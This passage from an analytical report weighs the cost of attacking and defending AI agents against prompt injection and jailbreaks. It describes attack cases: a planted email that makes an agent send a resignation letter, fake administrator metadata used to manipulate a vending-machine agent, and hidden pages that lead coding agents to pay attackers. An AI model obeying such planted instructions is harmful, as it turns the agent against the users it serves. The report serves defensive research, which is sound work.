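The evidence on success rates mostly suggests that the same attack costs more against newer models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several GPT models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted the entire set of human-written attacks from the Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in the same kind of test. If the two figures measure the same thing and a run costs the same, each success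 became more than 20 times as expensive.

Within ten attempts, CtH broke 93.8% of the AgentDyn cases on GPT-5.6 Luna but 47.3% on the newer GPT-6 Luna. Part of the drop is because CtH had trained against the older model but not the newer one.

When an attacker succeeds less often against a model, further training on that model can raise the success rate. CtH at first broke 35.5% of cases on Muse Spark 1.2, another model it had not trained against, and 82.3% after further training on it. When Damianakis and Psounis repeated one training stage, it took about 28,800 runs of the target, which would cost around $580 at two cents a run. A hardened model can thus impose a fixed cost on a determined attacker, after which each break may be cheap again. This does not apply to a model so robust that the attacker has no successes to learn from.

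Newer models are not always better attackers. In *T-MAP*, attacks written by DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved their harmful goal in 56.2% of cases, while those written by the newer GLM-5.1 did so in 23.4%. *T-MAP* suggests that weaker models write worse attacks and that better-aligned ones more often refuse to write them.

Trends in human effort are harder to identify. Contestants needed almost the same number of attempts per break in Gray Swan's spring 2025 challenge as in its later contest, but the two had different rules and targets, and an average over many models is weak evidence about the best-defended ones.

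### A dollar price for jailbreaks

The most careful dollar figures are for users who misuse a chatbot, not outsiders who hijack an agent. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Leaderboard* what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They tested the models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation.

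Their estimate has three main parts:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The imagined attacker draws candidate methods at random and tries each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about 100 requests, and the search ends when a candidate passes this longer test. The formula gives a higher cost if the successful candidates are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer independent ways to succeed.

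| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 in each field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 in each field |

Without the short first test, the attacker's estimated cost for hacking requests rises from $581 to about $6,200 on Gemini and from $206 to $954 on Grok.

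The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit. If none of N random candidates works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 3/N, so the attacker should expect to try at least N/3. The limit is the same for every combination of model and field where the test found no universal jailbreak, including biological weapons on Grok and Gemini. It therefore seems to depend more on the size of the test than on any one model's strength, and it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break. It also applies only to this pool of fixed methods, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target.

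Expertise lowers the price far more than cheaper tokens would. When an experienced red teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% on Grok and from 2% to 46% on Gemini. The dollar estimates are for random search by someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the expert's pay and the cost of building the tools.

Newer models were not always harder to break. Experts made ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in every other field they made at least as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3.

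### The missing price series

No one appears to have published what the same attack costs against successive agents. Yin and colleagues ran one attacker against two generations of a model, and Wallace and colleagues ran one against several generations, but neither group reported costs. Timm and colleagues tested the same methods on older and newer models, but they reported costs only for the newer ones, and they tested chatbots rather than agents.

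Such a series would cost little. Ten attempts on each of AgentDyn's 560 test cases is 5,600 runs, or about $310 per model at 5.6 cents a run, though robust models would need more attempts to produce any successes. The series would also need two attackers. One would never change, to show how quickly old attacks become less effective. The other would be retrained by its owner for each new model, to measure the cost of a break when training is included.

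## What it costs to turn found attacks into protection

Finding a new attack doesn't protect anyone until the developer has confirmed it, fixed the weakness behind it, tested the fix and released it. Automation has made some of these steps much cheaper than others. The value of the fix also depends on which attacks the developer found, because training an agent on thousands of similar attacks may protect it less than training it on a smaller, more varied set.

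### From a working attack to a released fix

Triage takes little work when the developer's own automated attacker finds the attack, because the attack comes with a full record of the run and the result of an automated check on whether the agent did the harmful thing. With an outsider's bounty report, a person may need to work out what the reporter is claiming.

Reproducing an attack is also cheap. Running it 20 more times costs about $1 at 5.6 cents a run, the price for Claude Opus 4.6 in the *T-MAP* search. The repeated runs also show how often the attack succeeds. Wallace and colleagues measured the average success of GPT-Red's attacks over several trials, used the weaker half to train GPT-5.6 and kept the stronger half to test it.

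Fixing a weakness is harder to automate than finding it. The developer usually has to retrain the model, change the safeguards around it or restrict what the agent may do, because correcting a single line of code rarely solves the problem.

A regression test then checks that the attack no longer works and that the agent still does its job. If 300 runs of an attack all fail, its true success rate is probably below 1%, and those runs cost about $17 at the same price. But the developer also has to test rewordings of the attack and a wide range of ordinary tasks. Someone then has to decide whether the new version is good enough to release.

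OpenAI described such a process for its Atlas browser agent in December 2025. Its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. In one example, a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the resignation letter.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model, and other safeguards. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a technique in real attacks, it can copy the technique into the same process.

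OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop" but gives no repair times or costs. Its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so OpenAI has a better chance of finding a weakness first. This helps only if OpenAI repairs the weakness quickly. OpenAI also says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, so it will have to keep paying for repairs. It also relies on users for some of the protection, advising them to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions.

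Because one round of training can fix many attacks, the repair cost per attack depends on how long the developer waits between releases. Suppose each release costs R, the red team finds d new kinds of attack a day, and each unfixed one causes an expected e dollars of harm a day. With T days between releases, an attack waits T/2 days on average, so the daily cost is

R/T + e × d × T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2R/(e × d)).

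Cheaper discovery of attacks can raise the total cost of repairs. In a made-up example, each release costs $90,000, one new kind of attack is found every five days, and each does $1,000 of harm a day until it is fixed. The developer should then release every 30 days. If automation finds attacks four times as fast, the best interval falls to 15 days. The release cost per attack halves, from $15,000 to $7,500, but monthly spending on releases doubles to $180,000.

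### Training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent works on a user's task, meets a planted attack along the way and receives a reward that depends on what it does. A simple reward is

reward = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that gives up whenever an email looks suspicious earns nothing. A model can refuse a jailbreak outright, but an agent facing a prompt injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email.

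OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6 and reported large gains:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought, a direct injection | GPT-Red | 95.9% failed, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Scenarios from the Gray Swan contest | GPT-Red | under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks from the contest | people | none succeeded |
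| Attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | mostly automated | just over 50% to 89% failed |

In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI also reports one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model had four months earlier. This figure is relative, so the failure rate could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 6% to 1%.

Attack success rates range from one in 2,000 to almost one in two. The range is wide partly because OpenAI designed the tests with the weakest results to be difficult, using the strongest attacks or kinds of task that the model had not trained on. Labelling errors also make a perfect score impossible on some tests. The "under 4%" result excludes safeguards outside the model, so the complete product should do better.

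These comparisons don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.6 differs from older models in many other ways and some of the older models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence from a smaller, controlled experiment. They compared defenders trained against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender and did so fastest, but the experiment covered only direct injections.

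According to OpenAI, the training did not reduce the model's ordinary capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. The announcement gives no figures for either claim, so it is unclear whether the training left the model's usefulness unchanged or reduced it slightly.

### Robustness to other attackers

Most of these tests used attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied the training attacks. The human attacks from the contest all failed, but people had written them against older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. A model can learn to recognise one attacker's methods without becoming equally resistant to other attackers.

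Yin and colleagues trained a version of CtH, an attacker from outside OpenAI, against GPT-5.6 Terra. They then tested it, without further training, on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the family. It succeeded on 2.9% of AgentDyn's test cases on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten attempts.

The Sol result probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve. CtH's success rate on Terra was initially similar, at 1.9% on the first attempt and 6.1% within ten, but training raised the second figure to 45.0%. Yin and colleagues did not train CtH against Sol, so it is unknown whether Sol would withstand a trained version.

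Sol's weaknesses were also concentrated in the GitHub cases. CtH broke 16.7% of them within ten attempts, compared with 2.5% of the daily-life cases. OpenAI had kept agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's robustness training to test on it, which might explain some of the gap, but nobody has checked this.

Training on one kind of attack can make an agent more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results. Those versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text a user had pasted into the chat.

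### When more attacks made a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence. The researchers ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small open model Qwen3-4B in 560 AgentDyn scenarios. PISmith broke 68.75% of the scenarios and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

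PISmith also needed fewer attempts per working attack, about 2.2 compared with 7.5 for RL-Hammer. It made 64 attempts in each of 250 training steps, while RL-Hammer made 128. A developer who looked only at yield and attempts per working attack would have chosen PISmith.

He and colleagues trained a copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then tested the copies in 40 AgentDojo scenarios. The tests used three attacks that were absent from the training: a fixed set of injections and two search programs that could revise an injection about 250 times. Each copy's score is its worst result against the three. When the copies were trained with reinforcement learning, attackers hijacked the one trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of scenarios and the one trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

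The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to act under attack as it did when there was no attack. The table gives the number of scenarios hijacked out of 40, including results for PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He and colleagues built as a remedy:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
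|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but two of those differences are only one or two scenarios. Even the gap between 19 and 11 could easily be luck, since a simple test of two equally good defences on 40 scenarios each would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, rightly calls the test small and tough. He and colleagues chose scenarios that simple attacks had already broken on an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't estimate how often attackers would succeed in general.

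RL-Hammer's apparent advantage in the largest gap may come partly from training that made the Qwen agent more cautious or less capable. The agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the one trained on PISmith's and 61.9% for the original. This explanation doesn't fit the Llama result with the same training method, where PISmith's attacks produced an agent that was slightly easier to hijack and also less useful.

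The training method mattered at least as much as the attacker. Supervised fine-tuning on the two older collections gave better protection than reinforcement learning but greatly reduced usefulness. The Llama agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 40.2% to about 16%.

### The proposed cause and PIPETTE's remedy

He and colleagues think the two older attack programs kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. Thousands of reworded attacks may therefore help fix only one weakness.

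To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. A second model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. For the Qwen model, the score for RL-Hammer's list stopped rising at about 0.20 early in training, and PISmith's also stalled. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60.

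These scores fit the explanation but don't prove it. He and colleagues did not check the judging model against people, and they say a lack of variety may not be the only cause. Damianakis and Psounis provide some support in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). They report that adding generated attacks that relied mostly on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

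PIPETTE-Red earns an extra reward for a successful attack when the strategies found so far explain it poorly:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack).

Every 25 training steps, the program adds new strategies to the list and keeps the old ones, so the attacker gains little by reusing an old one. This variety did not require many more attempts. PIPETTE-Red found 8,299 working attacks against Qwen in about 18,000 attempts, or 2.2 attempts per working attack, the same as PISmith. These figures exclude the cost of the models that describe and judge the attacks. PIPETTE-Red's collection was also the largest of the three, so a large collection is not a disadvantage if the attacks are varied enough.

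The other half of PIPETTE changes how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest outside text contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. During training, the program also compares how likely each word of the agent's response would be if the agent had been told to ignore the attack with how likely it would be if told to obey. The agent can then learn which words contributed to a mistake, while an ordinary reward shows only whether the whole task went well.

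The Qwen agent trained this way completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 for the original, so the method avoided the usual loss of usefulness. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time on average, down from 33.3%. Against the search programs, the full method cut the worst-case attack success rate from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, the most vulnerable of the three models tested against them.

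Those searches used a small attacking model with no special instructions for defeating PIPETTE, and a stronger attacker might do much better. PIPETTE also trains the agent only once. He and colleagues did not look for new weaknesses in the hardened agent, a step a developer would have to repeat before each later release.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* also reports a benefit from teaching an agent to check its actions. Adding this reasoning to supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2% and that of an adaptive search from 40.0% to 27.5%. It also recovered 5.1 percentage points of usefulness. A developer who already has plenty of attacks may therefore gain more from a better training method than from buying more attacks.

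### Restricting what the agent can do

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and limit what it may do with untrusted text. CaMeL, one of the strictest designs, splits the agent into two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, so an instruction planted in an email or web page can't add a step. The second reads the emails and web pages but has no tools, and only supplies values that the plan needs.

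CaMeL works well when its planner can predict what the task will involve. In He and colleagues' tests with text-based tools, it reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks on the Qwen agent from 33.3% to 1.7%, while the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 60 to 56.

Operating a computer screen is much less predictable. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type, so each plan had to cover pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises the planner could not see. Plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five calls on AgentDojo. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. A version based on Fides, another design, used 29.6 times as many because it sent the growing history back to the planner at every step.

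The design reduced the agent's usefulness more than the extra token use suggests. Foerster and colleagues report that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. The protected agent completed only 28% of 109 tasks on its first attempt, all of which an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could complete. Five attempts would use up to 9.4 times as many tokens as one unprotected run, and someone would still have to identify which attempt succeeded.

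CaMeL is also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the plan includes closing cookie notices, an attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement. An agent that clicks it is still following its plan exactly, but the click leads to a malicious website. Having a second model check the screen raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent and still did not reliably stop such attacks.

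Less strict restrictions can also make an agent less useful. Damianakis and Psounis tested three defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model: Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. In 351 scenarios, they replayed AutoPI injections that had worked on an undefended Qwen3.6-35B agent, trying each one once against every defence. The injections still worked in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. The defences also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attack success rates are lower limits, because AutoPI did not revise its injections to get past the defences.

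Filters cost less but can remove information the user needs. PromptGuard discards any text it flags, so the Qwen agent completed 25.5% of user tasks under attack, compared with 44.5% without a defence. MELON, which runs the agent twice, used 40% to 58% more tokens.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tokens used | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 28% fewer to 16% more | 3 points more |
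| PromptGuard | 10.3% | little change | 2 points more |
| MELON | 3.9% | 40% to 58% more | 7 points fewer |
| CaMeL, text-based tools | 1.7% | no figure | 4 points fewer |
| Progent, DRIFT and ROPE | 2.6% to 8.3% of attacks that had worked before | no figure | 18 to 32 points fewer |
| CaMeL, computer use | cannot add actions to the plan | 88% more | 28% of those an unprotected agent could do, on the first attempt |

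The first four rows come from the same Qwen3-4B agent, so they can be compared directly, while the last two involve other models and tasks. Fixed attacks are an easy test. Nasr and colleagues' search program broke MELON in most scenarios, though with a different model.

### The cost per unit of risk removed

A developer choosing between these defences needs to know what each prevented hijacking costs:

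cost per prevented hijacking = (cost of the defence + value of lost work) / (tasks × chance of meeting an attack × fall in the attack success rate).

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a month, one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and a defence cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 3%. The defence then prevents 27 hijackings a month. If the defence is adversarial training that costs $100,000, stays effective for a year and doesn't make the agent less useful, each prevented hijacking costs about $310. If new attacks force the developer to repeat the training every month, that cost rises to about $3,700.

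A defence outside the model costs money on every task, including the vast majority that contain no attack. If a task normally costs ten cents, using 1.88 times as many tokens adds $88,000 a month, or about $3,300 per prevented hijacking. If the defence also stops the agent from completing 20% of its tasks, and each completed task is worth $1, the lost work adds another $7,400 per prevented hijacking, more than twice the cost of the extra tokens. Such a defence makes more sense for agents that handle large payments or confidential files, where one hijacking could cost far more than $10,000.

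Published experiments provide only some of the figures needed to calculate the cost of protection. PIPETTE's attack search and the main stage of its defensive training took roughly 32,000 agent runs for the Qwen model, or about $650 at an assumed two cents a run. The average success rate of fixed attacks fell by 33 percentage points, so each point cost about $20. This estimate leaves out staff time, the helper models and the computation for updating the models. It is also unclear how much real harm a one-point drop on the benchmark prevents.

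For commercial agents, the largest gaps are in the bottom half of the formula. No published study appears to measure how often deployed agents encounter prompt injections or how much the average successful one costs its victim. OpenAI has not disclosed what it spent on GPT-Red, on training GPT-5.6 to resist it or on repairing Atlas. It is also unknown how long such training keeps working once attackers adapt, even though this duration changed the price twelvefold in the example above.

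Researchers have also rarely measured how much protection a defender gains for the money spent on attacks. Damianakis and Psounis know what AutoPI's varied attacks cost but have not trained a defender on them. He et al. trained defenders on three collections of attacks but did not give each attacker the same budget. A useful next experiment would be to spend the same amount on each source of attacks, train identical agents on the results, and test them against attackers that were not used in training any of them.

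## How cheaper attacks shift the balance as agents spread

A red team searches for attacks so that a developer can fix them. A criminal can run much the same search for profit, and will keep using an attack as long as it earns more than it costs. Cheaper searches help both the developer and the criminal. The spread of agents also helps both, because the criminal can reuse one injection on many agents and the developer can protect many agents with one fix.

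### When an attack pays

Suppose an attacker can reach N agents. The attack costs F to prepare and c for each agent targeted, succeeds with probability q, and brings in V when it succeeds. On average, it makes a profit when

N × (q × V − c) > F.

Suppose, for illustration, that an emailed injection works on one agent in 1,000 (q = 0.1%), earns $20 per success and costs one cent per agent. The attacker takes in an average of two cents per agent, which leaves one cent after the per-agent cost. To make a profit, the attacker needs more than 200,000 agents if preparing the attack took $2,000 worth of a person's time, but only more than 2,000 if an automated attacker found the injection for $20.

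The result is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Agents needed, F = $2,000 | Agents needed, F = $20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Each success earns $200 | about 10,500 | about 105 |
| Each target costs nothing | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate falls to 0.06% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate falls to 0.05% | never pays | never pays |

Cheap preparation makes smaller groups of agents worth attacking, but an attack that loses money on each target stays unprofitable however little the preparation costs. In this example, a developer only has to halve the success rate to make the attack unprofitable at any scale.

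Injections on web pages are harder to make unprofitable because the attacker pays once to publish the page, and each further visit by an agent costs nothing. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, points out that a single malicious page can affect many users and systems. When c is zero, a more robust agent raises the number of visits the attacker needs but never makes the attack unprofitable by itself. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a $20 attack that earns $20 per success needs an average of 100,000 visits to break even.

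Attackers also risk detection, which can cost them their accounts or a domain name and occasionally leads to an arrest. If each target carries a probability d of detection, and detection costs the attacker L, the condition becomes

N × (q × V − c − d × L) > F.

If the chance of detection is one in 100,000 per target and detection loses the attacker $500, the expected loss is half a cent per target, which doubles the number of agents needed to break even. If the chance is one in 50,000, the attack never makes a profit.

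Detection may also end the campaign, because the developer can then block the injection. If each targeted agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering this, the attacker on average reaches 100,000 agents and earns $1,000 before subtracting the preparation cost, F. An attacker who spent $2,000 on preparation loses $1,000, while one who spent $20 makes $980 and can start again with a new injection.

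Daniel Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, predicts in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (2026) that attackers will take more risks with tools they can replace cheaply. He thinks ransomware groups and criminals who sell access to hacked networks have the most to gain from automation, since they care more about volume than precision. Attackers with one carefully chosen target have more to lose if a noisy program gives them away.

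### One fix for many agents

A developer's costs are spread across agents in the same way. A $100,000 fix costs one cent per agent if it protects ten million agents and $200 per agent if it protects 500. The $20 attack above costs users an average of two cents per targeted agent, so the fix is worth buying for ten million agents, but for 500 it is worth buying only if the attack recurs very often. Some attacks also do far more harm than they earn, such as an injection that deletes a user's files and may bring the attacker nothing.

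But attackers and developers spread their costs over different groups of agents. An attacker can earn money from every product an injection works on, while a developer's fix usually protects only that developer's product. Suppose ten companies each have 1,000 agents that the attacker can reach, and an injection costs $20 to find. If it works on only one company's agents, the attacker earns $10 before set-up costs and so loses money. If it works on all ten companies' agents, the attacker earns $100, and eight of the companies have to fix the weakness before the attack stops being worth launching.

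The replays of Gray Swan contest attacks on other models showed that attacks vary a lot in how well they transfer. Agents can also share a weakness without being vulnerable to the same attack. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, and traces all four attacks to one flaw. An attacker who knows about such a flaw still has to find an injection for each product, but automated search makes this cheaper.

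The time a fix takes matters as much as its price. If the emailed injection reaches 10,000 agents a day, the attacker earns $100 a day. An attacker who spent $2,000 needs 20 days to recover the money, while one who spent $20 needs about five hours. A developer who fixes the weakness within a week makes the first attack unprofitable but not the second.

Some developers can deliver a fix to everyone at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas. But a company that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own servers has to install a new version itself. Many businesses are slow even with ordinary updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

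### Rehearsing an attack on a copy

GPT-Red's attack on the agent running the vending machine in OpenAI's office shows how an attacker can make its mistakes where defenders won't see them. The agent, Vendy, was built by Andon Labs. It talked to customers on Slack, tracked stock, set prices and ordered products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a close simulation of it. GPT-Red could message the simulated agent and see which tools the agent called in response.

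After trying many messages, GPT-Red found that it could pose as a trusted administrator by adding fake metadata to its text. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals: the price cut, the underpriced order and the cancellation. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested by July 2026.

Rehearsal changes the attacker's odds because a failure in a simulation can't alert anyone. Let p be the chance that an attempt on the real system succeeds, and s the chance that a failed attempt leads to detection. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

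p / (p + s − p × s).

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or is detected. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, the attacker succeeds 17% of the time and gets caught the other 83%. If the attacker first makes 100 attempts on a copy of the system, at two cents each, and finds an injection that works on the real system half the time, the chance of success before detection rises to 95%, for an extra $2.

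How much an attacker gains from practising on a copy of an agent depends on how closely the copy resembles the real one. Anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and practise on their own account, with a fake inbox and files. A company's private agent is harder to copy because outsiders don't know its instructions or tools. The simulation of Vendy was unusually good, and the experiment covered only one agent, whose operators were not trying to catch GPT-Red. But Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red only a partial account of Vendy's model and software, so an attacker doesn't need a perfect description.

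If a simulation is good enough for an attacker to prepare an attack, the agent's owner can also use one to look for the same weakness before launch. The owner should find the simulation much easier to build than an attacker would.

### Who has the better tools

Large developers have better attackers than anyone else. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and separate from the models it sells, so criminals can't rent it. GPT-Red also gets more information from each failed attempt than an outsider could, because it often receives the target's token log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each piece of the target's response was. These show progress when a new draft makes the harmful action ten times more probable but still very unlikely, a change an outsider would miss because both attempts fail in the same way.

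Criminals can use what researchers have published, such as AutoPI's method, PIMiner's written strategies and the trained version of CtH. With an open-weight model, criminals can also run the attacker and a practice target on their own machines, where no provider can block them.

Refusals by commercial models give limited protection against such attackers. In the hacking tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs, while the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. With the higher spending cap, DeepSeek solved 86.4% of the challenges at $1.45 each, compared with 76.2% at $3.18 each for Claude Opus 4.8. A criminal attempting these challenges would have lost little by using the open model.

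The results were different for defence, which Kassianik and colleagues tested by having the models search a fictional company's security logs to investigate two simulated intrusions. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points and DeepSeek v4 Flash 73.0%. Fable 5's safety filter triggered a refusal in only 5 of 93 defensive runs, so it hindered attackers much more than defenders. Legitimate security teams therefore had access to better tools for this work than someone limited to DeepSeek.

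Extra spending helped DeepSeek more in attack than in defence. A higher spending cap raised its success rate on the hacking challenges by about ten percentage points, but doubling the cap on the investigations, from $2.10 to $4.20 per run, added less than one point to its score. A defender may therefore be unable to match an attacker by spending the same amount, though investigating an intrusion is a different job from finding prompt injections before a release. The log data and questions are also public, so some models may have remembered answers.

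The developers' lead may not last. Fabian expects open-weight models to match the cybersecurity skills of the best models of August 2026 within 6 to 12 months, and criminals can strip the safety training from models they download. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that a lead matters little once performance approaches a ceiling. If a free attack program already succeeds against a weak agent in nearly every scenario, a private one that succeeds in slightly more gives the agent's developer no useful warning. The lead matters more for robust agents, where GPT-Red may find weaknesses that free programs can't.

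Whether researchers should publish their attackers depends partly on who can act on the information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that openness usually helps software defenders, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. An army gains much less from publishing a map of its minefields, since outsiders have little to teach it. By the same reasoning, publishing prompt injections helps defenders when the developer can retrain its model. A company running an old, unmaintained model is in a position closer to the army's, because attackers learn of a weakness that nobody will fix.

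### Attacks on agents in the wild

Until recently, nearly all known prompt injections against agents came from researchers. Google looked for others by scanning Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. It first searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to classify the text by purpose and had people check the results. Most of the matching text came from articles about prompt injection.

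The real injections Google found included pranks, instructions to recommend a particular business, and attempts to keep AI crawlers away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and looked like the work of individuals running experiments. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year, although two points in time are a weak basis for a forecast. Google published no absolute count, and the archive leaves out most social media. The number of agents reading the web probably also grew, so each agent may have faced no more attacks than before.

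Other injections look more like crime. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military glasses" with hidden instructions for AI ad reviewers to approve it. It knew of no confirmed case of such text fooling an ad reviewer in actual use. Unit 42 has also seen pages designed to make agents send payments, and it counted 22 techniques for building and hiding the injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that another security company, Forcepoint, found the same templates on several websites, which suggests some attackers share tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

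The clearest example of an attack meant to make money came in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found a fake software documentation page. Its hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 language models, and four of them paid.

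If those models were equally common among visiting agents and all could make payments, the page would earn about 46 cents per visit and recover a $100 set-up cost after about 220 visits. But most coding agents don't have a wallet. If only one in 1,000 could pay without asking its user, the attacker would need about 220,000 visits to break even. Zscaler's test doesn't show how many agents visited the real page or whether any of them paid.

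A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two of the 26 models accepted it as genuine, but neither did when Zscaler also provided the real site for comparison. Zscaler compares these attacks with phishing, in which criminals trick people instead of programs.

Attackers may be able to target people and agents with the same attack. The fake documentation page, for example, tried to cheat human developers as well as agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that in October the email security company Sublime Security saw hidden injections inside false invoices for around $88,000. The visible message pressed a company's financial controller to pay quickly for a 10% discount, while the hidden text addressed any agent reading the email. Someone already sending such invoices can add hidden text at almost no extra cost. F and c are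 then close to zero, so even a tiny chance of success makes the addition worthwhile.

Criminals may soon have better tools for attacking agents. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they were developing some specifically for this purpose. Criminals already use agents to attack other systems. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a campaign by a financially motivated attacker, which seems to have been conventional hacking done faster.

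Prompt injections can come from legitimate companies as well as criminals. Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and agreed to stop after the practice became public, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A well-known company has a reputation to lose if it is caught, so the threat of publicity deters it much more than it deters an anonymous website.

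No one appears to have published totals for the money lost to these attacks or the agents hijacked. Security companies report the attacks their products detect, and they benefit from interest in the threat. Victims may also be unaware of an attack.

### How many holes each side has to find

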